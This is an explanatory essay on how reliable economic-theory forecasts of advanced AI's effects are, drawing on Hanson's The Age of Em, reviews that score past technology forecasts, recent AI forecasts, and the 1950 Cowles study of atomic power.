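# How reliable are forecasts of advanced AI's social effects built on established economic theory?

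## How economic theory is used to forecast a technology's effects

Economists sometimes forecast a technology's social effects by assuming that it has already arrived, with a given cost and given abilities, and then using ordinary economic theory to work out what happens to jobs, wages, prices, firms and growth. This is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. For example, someone can forecast that aluminium output will rise if the price of electricity halves, without forecasting whether it will.

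Interest in using economic theory to forecast a technology's effects has grown with interest in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody has data on an economy with such AI, so forecasters rely on theory established in other settings. We can partly test whether this is safe, because economists did the same with earlier technologies and enough time has passed to check their forecasts.

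### The four steps

Machine translation is an example. The forecaster first states a condition precisely enough that a reader could later tell whether it had come true, such as that software translates a contract as well as a professional does, at a tenth of the price. The forecaster then chooses a theory, which should be one economists have tested many times, such as the rule that buyers move towards the cheaper of two close substitutes and buy more of a thing when its price falls. The third step is to derive the consequences. Translation gets cheaper, firms translate documents they used to leave alone, and translators earn less for the work that software now does, unless the extra volume creates enough checking and editing to make up for it. Last, the forecaster attaches sizes and dates, which requires knowing how much more translation people buy at the lower price and how long clients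 take to trust the software.

A forecast can go wrong at any of these points. The condition may never hold. A theory that worked in one setting may fail in another. The derivation may leave out an offsetting effect, such as checking and editing, and the numbers may be inaccurate.

### *The Age of Em*

The most detailed attempt to do this for AI is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also has a master's degree in physics and spent nine years as a research programmer. The book starts from a hypothetical technology called brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular human brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, then run a model of it on a fast computer. The model, which Hanson calls an "em", could work as the original brain did. His main method is to assume that ems are cheap to make, then repeatedly apply standard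 consensus science until he has a self-consistent picture of a world with ems.

Hanson assumes that people can copy an em (an emulated human brain) exactly, and can run it faster or slower at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully change an em's mind beyond a few tweaks, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Where he needs a number, he uses the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier. Finally, he assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. This last assumption has become less plausible, because by late 2026 AI built without copying any brain does a good deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

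Some of the conclusions in Hanson's (2012) conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, don't depend on the machines being copies of people ("ems"). He sorted his conclusions by the assumption each one needs. Some, such as bigger organisations and more specialised jobs, follow from any large, rich future. Others, such as falling wages and explosive growth, need only robots, which he defines as factory-made machines that can replace people at most of what they do on the job. These conclusions would therefore apply to software AI as well. Only those about how ems live, gossip and fall in love require the machines to be copies of people.

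The book uses physics and computer science for hardware, energy and cooling; economics for wages, growth and finance; and sociology and psychology for friendship, status and ritual. Three of its inferences show how it combines these fields.

Today a firm that needs more workers has to bid for them because nobody can manufacture people, but a firm that needs another em (an emulation of a scanned human brain) can rent more hardware and make a copy. As long as an em earns more than its hardware costs, making another is profitable, so copying continues until the wage falls close to that cost. This requires scans of enough different people that no small group can hold out for higher pay. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful mental tweaks exist, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

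Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until pay sinks to subsistence. According to a discussion of the book on the economics site Econlib, Malthus's model has failed colossally for biological humans for centuries but suits minds that people can copy like software. Hanson thinks the model also fits most humans before the industrial era. Either way, a "well-tested" theory has passed its tests under particular circumstances, and the forecaster has to judge whether the new condition brings those circumstances back.

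The growth forecast rests on diminishing returns. In the talk, Hanson said that a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500, so the slow supply of people limits growth even when an economy can make machines quickly. If factories could also make substitutes for people, that limit would disappear. He estimates that the em economy would double every few weeks, compared with every 15 years or so now. He bases this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on extrapolating from two past accelerations in growth, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. The prediction that growth would speed up seems to me far better supported than the doubling time of a few weeks.

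Hanson's forecast about cities combines physics with economics. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react. An em running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Ems within 15 kilometres of each other can therefore meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. Traffic, which limits the size of human cities, would matter much less, but ems would still gain from being close together, so most would crowd into a few huge, dense cities. The physics is solid, but the economic step is weaker. Baum (2017), reviewing the book in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, points out that Hanson supports the claim about continued gains from crowding with a popular article on the size of Amazon's data centres.

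Another critic, writing on Econlib in 2016, accepted Hanson's premise but still found his reasoning not very rigorous. Hanson claims only that, if his key assumptions hold, his analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations.

### The case for using social science

Hanson (2009), in *The economics of brain emulations*, argued that technologists can often foresee a particular technology in some detail, but then mostly use "amateur intuitions about the social world" to predict what it will do. Partly as a result, they struggle to identify which technologies will matter most. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson recalled technology people telling him over the years that nobody can foresee social consequences at all. He said he wrote his book to show that one could say a lot about a concrete scenario by working it out carefully.

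Hanson is about as critical of his fellow economists. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he complains that they trust their own folk forecasts of technology just as "techies" trust their folk economics. He proposes that engineers say what will be feasible and at what cost, and that economists then work out the effects. The economist he was criticising replied that he cites theory to explain why it is convincing, not to make people defer to economists. That seems the right standard, since a professional's model deserves more trust than an amateur's hunch only if it predicts better. Hanson gives this kind of reason for starting from competitive, lightly regulated markets, which he says economists are "pretty reliable" at predicting.

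### Five kinds of output

A single forecast usually contains several claims of different kinds, and a forecaster can get one right and the next one badly wrong.

| Output | Example from *The Age of Em* | What the forecaster needs besides theory |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Wages fall | Very little |
| Size | Wages end within about a factor of four of hardware cost | Costs, and measurements of how buyers and sellers respond |
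| Timing | The economy doubles every few weeks | How fast people build, adopt and reorganise |
| Who gains and loses | Owners of capital get rich; people who live on wages lose them | Who owns what |
| How institutions respond | Firms and cities adopt new kinds of auctions and betting markets | Politics, law and habit |

Forecasting the timing means estimating both when the condition comes true and how quickly the effects follow. Economics can help only with the second. To estimate the first, Hanson asked AI researchers how far their subfields had come in 20 years as a share of the distance to human ability. From the median answers of 5 to 10%, he projected on The Jim Rutt Show that reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. Progress since then has made that estimate look far too long, but it doesn't change his account of what cheap human-level machines would do to wages.

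The method has the most trouble with institutions, because forecasters tend to assume them at the start. Hanson said in his talk that he was using the absence of regulation as a reference point, not predicting it, but his account of who gains depends on that assumption. He expects humans who own shares or land to live well on fast-growing investments, and compares them to today's retirees, who are not killed for their savings. Baum finds this too optimistic, since ems that far outperform humans could surely trick or threaten them out of their wealth. The dispute depends on whether property law survives, which supply and demand cannot settle.

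### Four terms

Getting from a direction to a size takes a few standard measures.

**Cost share** is the fraction of a firm's or a whole economy's total costs that comes from one input. If a bakery spends $100,000 a year, including $5,000 on electricity, its electricity cost share is 5%.

**Elasticity of substitution** measures how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. For inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ with prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

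σ = − (% change in *x*₁/*x*₂) ÷ (% change in *p*₁/*p*₂).

If machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 5% more machine time per hour of labour, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. When σ is below 1, buyers substitute too little to offset the fall in price, so an input's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper. Between ems and humans, σ would be very high, since an em can do nearly anything that the human it was copied from could do.

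**Total factor productivity** is output per unit of all inputs combined. In a common textbook form, output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, α is the weight on capital and *A* is total factor productivity. A factory that makes 3% more with the same workers, machines and materials has raised its total factor productivity by 3%. An economy can grow fast with little growth in total factor productivity. Hanson's em economy, for example, grows mainly by adding hardware and ems.

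**Comparative advantage** is the principle that each worker or machine is best used where its relative cost is lowest, even if another is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to operate and leave the typing to him. People often cite the principle to argue that humans will always have work. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson answers that this holds while both humans and machines are scarce. Once makers can produce more machines than anyone needs, humans may lose their work, as horses did after the car arrived. Employers can still use the principle to decide whom to assign to which task, but it does not guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level.

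### Ordinary software as the condition

Hanson next proposed to apply the method to a less exotic scenario. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* describes his plan to assume that human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with costs and values distributed much as in past software and no single actor in control. In the first year he would collect the best models of what software costs to write, test and adapt. In the second he would apply them to AI near human level, and in the third he would refine the results for a wider audience. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than the one to ems, because half-finished AI software is worth money, whereas a partial emulation is worth very little.

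Open Philanthropy funded the project in June 2016 with $264,525 over three years, and later added money for teaching costs, bringing the total to $277,435. In its grant page, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), it acknowledged the risk that advanced AI might turn out very different from other software, which would make the scenario foreseeably unlikely. Hanson responded to this concern in *AI As Software Grant* by asking anyone who expected the software that eventually does nearly all jobs to differ from the previous seventy years of software to describe the difference in terms that engineers or economists would recognise. He offered to try to extend his models to fit.

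### Why nuclear power, automation and computing

It is too early to test the method on either of Hanson's scenarios, but it can be tested on three older technologies, because economists wrote detailed forecasts of each before its effects were known. Around 1950, before any commercial reactor ran, they worked out what atomic electricity might do for particular industries. In the 1950s and 1960s they argued over whether automation would leave people without jobs. They then forecast how computers would affect managers, the size of firms, prices and the location of work.

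These three cases cover most of the inferences that forecasters now make about AI. Nuclear power tests reasoning from the price of one input, automation tests reasoning about machines that replace labour, and computing tests reasoning about a technology that spreads into nearly every firm. None of these technologies could do all paid work, though, so a correct forecast about cheaper electricity or faster calculation doesn't show that the same reasoning would work for a machine that could.

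## How past forecasts can be scored, and what broad reviews found

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which funded Hanson's study of AI as software, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its researchers, looked for track records of such forecasts and concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was hard to learn much from them.

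### Why old forecasts teach so little

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate those forecasts had to be. Another forecast from that year predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a computer that plays superb chess but does nothing else would count. By contrast, anyone with the figures can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

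Sometimes a forecast is hard to check because nobody has the right figures. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Few long-range forecasters said how confident they were, so it is hard to tell how well they judged their own knowledge. Someone who got half her predictions right judged it well if she gave each a 50% chance, but was overconfident if she gave each 90%. Forecasters can also look good by choosing easy questions. To show skill, a forecast must therefore beat a baseline, which is a simple rival forecast such as "the trend continues". Muehlhauser found that old forecasting exercises rarely allow such a comparison. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody involved in even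 the most prominent exercises seems to have gone back to check the results.

Selective memory adds a further bias. Muehlhauser points out that writers on long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts or a few famous failures, depending on whether they think it works. A fair review therefore has to choose its forecasters before checking how accurate they were.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking political experts precise questions with fixed answers, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. But most of the "long-term" results he published in 2005 covered only three to five years. Muehlhauser notes that accuracy fell towards chance over that span, though by less than he had assumed from how people cite the result. Tetlock also asked about matters such as whether a country's growth would speed up or slow down, not about the effects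 of a new technology.

### Scoring a conditional forecast

Conditional forecasts are hard to score when the condition is never met. In 1960 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke imagined that, perhaps before the end of the century, huge factories would use cheap fusion power to extract magnesium, copper and other metals from seawater. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) lists this among the predictions that scorers marked wrong. It was wrong, but cheap fusion power never arrived, so nobody learned whether it would have made seawater worth mining.

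A scorer should therefore first check whether the forecast's condition came true. If it did not, the forecast of effects counts as neither right nor wrong, although the forecaster may lose marks for expecting the condition. *The Age of Em* may never be scored, because its condition may never come true.

If the condition did come true, the scorer can grade the direction, size and timing of the effect separately. Direction is the easiest to get right by luck, because a random guess among three answers (up, down or no real change) is right a third of the time, and "up" is likely to be right for anything that has risen for decades.

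For size, a simple measure of skill compares the forecast's error with the baseline's:

skill = 1 − |forecast − outcome| ÷ |baseline − outcome|.

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose an economist forecasts that cheap machine translation will triple the volume of translated text in ten years. Volume has been growing by 7% a year, so the trend alone would roughly double it. If volume ends up 2.6 times as large, the economist has missed by 0.4 and the trend by 0.6, so the economist's score is about 0.33. If volume ends up 2.2 times as large, the economist was right that growth would exceed the trend, but has missed by 0.8 while the trend missed by only 0.2, so the score is about −3.

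Scoring a forecast's timing requires a margin of error. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study that Muehlhauser commissioned, Carie Mullins (2018) allowed an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 was on time if it happened between 1997 and 2003. For a conditional forecast, time should be measured from when the condition is met, since economic theory doesn't provide a way to predict when engineers will succeed.

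### Forecasts of inventions

Most broad reviews don't separate these marks, and many of the forecasts they cover concern only whether a technology would arrive. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to mark the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted an item as accurate if its average mark was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.

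Albright reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) that the panel judged fewer than half the forecasts good and timely. About 80% were right in computers and communication, but none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. The top-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and pervasive business use of computers. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

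Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts from 1967 came true. He thinks they expected 90 to 95% to come true, which would make them wildly overconfident. But nobody polled other experts at the time about the same items, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45% is a good score.

Albright wondered whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing more predictable than other fields. That seems likely, because a forecaster who can count on a component getting cheaper for 30 years can work out which products will become affordable. But "pervasive business use of computers" is a forecast about whether businesses would buy computers, so Kahn and Wiener could get it right without knowing how computers would affect clerks.

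In a broader review, Mullins and her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, mostly by governments, industry bodies and strategy firms, and were able to check 435 of them. She found that forecasters who extrapolated trends did better than those who relied on expert opinion, and that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. Every method beat what she called an uninformed guess, though Muehlhauser does not find her model of guessing convincing. The result about trends is more useful here, because it suggests that assuming a trend will continue is a hard baseline to beat.

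### Why verdicts on futurists differ

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score people who had not become famous for being right. He asked Arb Research to score only the nonfiction predictions of Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and paid contractors to score the hundreds of predictions it found.

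The scorers could settle 389 predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and they judged 171 of them (44%) right. Asimov and Clarke were each right nearly half the time, and Heinlein 32% of the time. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine" because many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious.

Another reviewer was much harsher. This reviewer took futurists from a list on Wikipedia, scored their predictions as literally written, and rated no one with a scorable record more than 10% accurate.

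The treatment of near misses explains a little of this gap. Arb classed 69 predictions as ambiguous or near misses, and Karnofsky left these out of his percentages. If all 69 counted as wrong, the hit rate would fall from 44% to 37%, still far above 10%. Most of the difference must come from which forecasters the reviewers scored and what they accepted as a prediction. The stricter reviewer threw out claims that something "may well" happen, because such claims can't be proved wrong, while Arb gave credit for some of them.

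The inventor Ray Kurzweil's scores depend heavily on which predictions are scored and who scores them. The strict reviewer gave him 7%. Karnofsky cites two other projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Scorers judged about as many of his predictions for 2009 to be at least weakly true as at least weakly false. Among his predictions for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by almost three to one.

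Arb's scoring could also be harsh. It marked as incorrect Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". A reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post on the discussion forum LessWrong. People reached orbit in 1961, so the mark makes sense only if "space travel" means something like regular passenger flights.

The 44% and 10% figures are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Arb's scorers rated difficulty by guessing how far each prediction departed from what people thought at the time. The three writers got 25 of the 62 hardest predictions right, or 40%, so their successes were not all easy ones. But the scorers already knew the outcomes, which can make a correct prediction look easier than it was.

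### Forecasts of social effects

Forecasting whether offices will adopt computers is a different task from forecasting how computers will affect office workers. In the few reviews that separate forecasts of adoption from forecasts of social effects, forecasters did worse on social effects.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. General technical knowledge was at best weakly linked to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was not linked to it at all.

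Arb's scores support the same conclusion. Its scorers separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for the first group and for the total, so subtracting gives the figures for the second group.

| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about its economic or cultural effects |
|---|---|---|
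| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers forecast effects less accurately than technologies. They may still have reasoned well from technology to society, because a forecast of an effect fails if either the technology or the effect doesn't appear. Suppose the technologies behind the right-hand column arrived 51% of the time, like those in the left-hand column, and that no effect could happen without its technology. Then the writers were right about effects in 35 ÷ 51, or roughly 70%, of the cases in which the technology arrived, even though about two-thirds of all their forecasts of effects were wrong. This estimate is rough, because the two columns contain different predictions and some effects would have happened without the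 technology.

Of Mullins's six subject areas, which included energy, population and the environment, forecasts of the economy were the least accurate. This is discouraging, but it is little evidence about how reliably economists can reason from a technology to its effects. The economic forecasts she assessed included items such as world output growing by 3.5% a year through the 1990s, and she excluded causal forecasts, which predict that one thing will bring about another.

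*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by a writer who had tracked down many old predictions, gives a similar impression without numbers. The writer thought past futurists were fairly good at judging what would be technically possible, but showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which working inventions would make commercial sense.

A 1983 study of early forecasts about the telephone, by the communication scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool, gives a hint about what makes forecasts succeed. According to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet*, Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, and that few of the forecasts involved any market analysis. The combination makes sense because an engineer can estimate what a telephone line will cost, but someone still has to work out who will pay for one. Hanson's proposal that engineers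 supply costs and economists supply consequences rests on the same idea. However, Pool already knew which forecasts had succeeded when he looked for what their makers had in common.

Book and Frontani, working with students at Elon University, applied Pool's approach to the internet. They collected 244 statements published between 1993 and 1995 in *The New York Times*, *Wired*, other newspapers and magazines, and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. Many concern social effects, including a cashless society, a more democratic world, better schools and new places to work. The researchers sorted the statements by theme, so the collection is a good record of what prominent people expected but doesn't show how often they were right. It also leaves out people whose views editors did not think worth printing. That may matter less than it seems, because Book and Frontani cite an experiment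 in which high school students predicted a technology's success as accurately as industry experts and academics did.

Almost no one seems to have scored a large set of economic forecasts about a technology by setting aside those whose conditions were never met and comparing the rest with a baseline. The main exception is official job projections, which government statisticians review regularly. The broad reviews therefore can't show how reliable forecasts based on economic theory are. They do give reason to expect more errors in forecasts of a technology's effects than in forecasts of inventions, and to distrust forecasters who are 90% sure.

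### Recent forecasts of AI

People have begun to score forecasts about AI too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with the expectations of various groups, including AI experts, the public, company leaders and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Todd, who writes about AI, also scored his own forecasts, some of which he had made as a member of the forecasting panel LEAP.

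| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
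| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel on the two tests, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

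Todd traces his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how low test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the comparable rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had been thinking of something closer to 12%. Because the first mistake affected several forecasts, the six misses in the table are not independent, and they may stem in good part from one wrong guess about the trend.

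One exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that described an especially fast route to superhuman AI. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they forecast, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. Yet the scenario underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Todd notes that it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

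Most of Todd's questions are about how quickly the condition is coming true, and only a few are about its consequences. On the largest economic question, he and most other forecasters correctly expected no big effects on GDP or employment by now, as did anyone who assumed that the old trend would continue.

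## Estimating the size of an effect from an input's share of costs

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a cheaper input is to multiply its share of costs by the percentage fall in its price. Suppose a bakery spends $5,000 of its $100,000 costs on electricity. If electricity gets 20% cheaper, the bakery saves $1,000, or 1% of its costs (5% × 20%), and can bake about 1% more bread for the same money. Economists applied this reasoning to atomic power in the late 1940s, using energy's share of costs, and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied it to AI in 2024.

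### Why the rule works

The calculation ignores anything the bakery might do in response, such as replacing a gas oven with an electric one. For a small price change this hardly matters. If the bakery was already keeping its costs as low as it could, the last switch from gas to electricity neither saved nor lost money at the old prices. Slightly cheaper electricity makes a few more switches worthwhile, but each of them saves very little. So if *c* is the cost of making one unit of output, *p* is the price of the input and *s* is its cost share,

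% fall in *c* ≈ *s* × % fall in *p*.

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that a similar rule holds for a whole economy. As *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) states the theorem,

growth in total factor productivity = sum over industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (industry's productivity growth).

The weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to each other as well as to households. Suppose farms sell $60 of wheat to bakeries, which sell $100 of bread to households, and the economy makes nothing else. GDP is $100, so farms have a weight of 0.6 and bakeries a weight of 1. If farms grow the same wheat with 10% fewer inputs, they free $6 of resources, enough for roughly 6% more bread. The rule gives the same 6% (0.6 times 10%), even though farms sell nothing to households.

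For the same reason, a forecaster who uses all sales of electricity, not only sales to households, has already counted the electricity used to make aluminium, including the aluminium in aircraft. Adding an allowance for these indirect effects would count them twice.

### When an input becomes free

For large price changes the forecaster also needs to know how much more of the input people will use. A common model assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same at every price. If *s* is the cost share at the start and *p* is the new price as a fraction of the old one, unit cost becomes this fraction of what it was:

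*c* = [*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(1−σ)).

When σ is below 1 and the price falls to zero, the term containing *p* disappears, which leaves

*c* = (1 − *s*)^(1/(1−σ)).

If the amounts of all other inputs stay the same, output rises to 1/*c* times its old level. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Making an input with a 2% share free cuts unit cost to 0.98², or about 0.96, so output rises by about 4%. For an input with a 60% share, unit cost falls to 0.4², or 0.16, and output rises to 6.25 times its old level. The figures here and in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

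| σ | Free input had a 2% cost share | Free input had a 60% cost share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 2% more output | 2.5 times the output |
| 0.5 | 4% more output | 6.25 times the output |
| 0.9 | 22% more output | About 9,500 times the output |

Unless σ is close to 1, an input with a 2% share can't transform the economy, however cheap it gets. For an input with a 60% share, which is roughly labour's share of income in rich countries, the size of the effect depends almost entirely on σ. Economists can measure σ only at prices people have faced, so they have no good way to choose between estimates of 2.5 and 9,500. A forecast about free electricity is therefore far more reliable than one about free labour, even if both use the same formula.

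The physicist Leo Szilard gave an example in an early post-war talk, *Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble*. With coal at $10 a ton, as in England, a steam plant's electricity might cost about 9.5 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent). If coal were free, the electricity would still cost about 4.5 mills, because the plant must pay for its boilers and turbines. Szilard concluded that atomic electricity would cost more than hydroelectricity even if atomic energy were free. In the coal example, free fuel would roughly halve the cost of electricity. If electricity made up 2% of the economy's costs, free fuel would cut those costs by only about 1%.

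### The Cowles study of atomic power

The Cowles Commission, a group of economists at the University of Chicago known for their use of mathematics, produced the first comprehensive study of what atomic power would do to the economy. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950) compared the costs of atomic and conventional power, then examined the industries that might use atomic power, and then its effects on economic development.

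The study used the conditional method. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power*, a 1947 paper in the *American Economic Review*, had already separated the cost of atomic energy from the effects it would have if people used it. It considered only electricity, which it predicted would be the first important use of a reactor's heat.

No one was running a commercial reactor yet, so all the cost estimates were rough. A group of scientists told Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, that atomic power would cost 23% more than power from coal at $7 a ton. According to Time's *Science* column, they thought a 75,000-kilowatt plant would cost $25 million. *The Future of Atomic Energy* (DuBridge, 1947) gave the same price for a 100,000-kilowatt plant. DuBridge, a physicist and president of Caltech, found it hard to see how uranium power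 could ever be very cheap.

The Cowles economists concluded that the cost of atomic power would depend on capital charges (interest and the gradual repayment of the plant's cost), not on uranium or thorium. They also expected a plant's electricity to cost about the same throughout the plant's life, according to *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary of their work in the *Harvard Business Review*. Both conclusions make sense if fuel is a tiny share of the total cost.

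Tybout (1957), in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, later estimated that share, putting uranium metal at 0.0187 mills per kilowatt-hour out of a total of 7 to 10 mills. If uranium became ten times as expensive, electricity would cost only about 2% more. Tybout thought that even a hundredfold rise would do no serious harm, but this is harder to accept because it would add roughly a fifth to a quarter to the cost of electricity.

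### From industries to national income

The book covers aluminium, iron and steel, flat glass, cement, bricks, phosphate fertiliser, fixed nitrogen, chlorine and caustic soda, railways and home heating. The economists compared energy costs with total production costs in these industries and considered where firms would locate.

It helps to treat industries separately because the same fall in an input's price can save them very different amounts. Suppose an aluminium smelter spends 20% of its costs on electricity and a brickworks spends 1%. If the price of electricity falls by a quarter, the smelter saves 5% of its costs and the brickworks saves only 0.25%. The brickworks may also burn a lot of coal, but cheaper electricity reduces that expense only if the firm can replace its kilns with electric ones at a reasonable price. Steelmakers faced a similar choice. Tybout, citing the Cowles study,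 mentions that they could extract the metal with electricity instead of coal, but at a higher cost. Studying an industry can help establish how cheap electricity must become before such a switch saves money, which the industry's present cost share does not show.

DuBridge calculated that a pound of uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, gives as much heat as about 1,500 tons of coal. Because the fuel weighs so little, an atomic plant could run far from any coalfield, and a smelter could move closer to its ore or its customers. The smelter would then save on freight, in addition to any saving on electricity.

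The Commission turned to Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, to extend the analysis from industries to the whole economy. In *Herbert Simon*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls being responsible for the macroeconomic parts and using two tools. One was the Cobb-Douglas function, the textbook formula for output from capital and labour, which assumes that σ equals 1 and so keeps every cost share constant. The other was activity analysis, then new, which describes an economy as a set of production processes, each with its own mix of inputs, and is used to find the best combination of processes. Because some processes make inputs for others, economists can use activity analysis to trace the effects of cheaper electricity through the goods made with it.

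Electricity sales were roughly 2% of American national income around 1950. With that share, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that halving the price of electricity lowers unit costs to 0.5^0.02, or 98.6% of their old level, which raises output by about 1.4%. Cutting the price by 90% raises output by 4.7%. This is a simplified version of the reasoning, but any estimate that starts from such a small share will be small unless the elasticity of substitution, σ, is well above 1.

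Economists were less sure about poor regions, where cheap power might allow industries that did not yet exist. The book's last chapter is about industrialising what people then called backward areas. *Atomic Power and Economic Development* (1949), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that analysts did not understand regional development well enough to predict a new technology's effect on a particular economy. A region without factories also has almost no industrial spending on electricity from which to calculate a share.

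### What others expected

Many people expected atomic power to have a far larger effect. *Into the Atom Age*, a 1954 newspaper article from London, called its development "one of the great turning-points in the economic history of mankind" and reported that the Oxford physicist Sir Francis Simon expected the world to rely mainly on nuclear fuels by about 2050. Time's *Atomic Energy* said a congressional committee's survey put the United States on the brink of a "startling revolution" in electricity, farming and industry, although the survey itself was heavily qualified. The New Republic (1947) called atomic energy the basis of an "alchemical industry".

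The best argument for such hopes was that energy and income rise together. Tybout reported that between 1900 and 1950 American real national income grew by a factor of 3.83 and energy use by a factor of 3.48. People also learned to get 2.7 times as much useful energy from the same fuel, so the useful energy they consumed grew more than ninefold. He also cited a cross-country study in which a 3% rise in income went with a 2% rise in energy use.

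These figures show that rich countries use a lot of energy, but they don't show that cheap energy made those countries rich, since people with higher incomes buy cars and heat more rooms. To estimate the effect of cheaper energy, a forecaster has to ask what people could do with the money they save. In an economy that already has plenty of coal, the amount people spend on energy limits those savings.

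### Scoring the atomic power forecasts

The condition was only half met. Utilities built many reactors, which have supplied about 20% of American electricity for years, but the reactors cost far more than early forecasters expected, so nobody found out what very cheap atomic power would have done.

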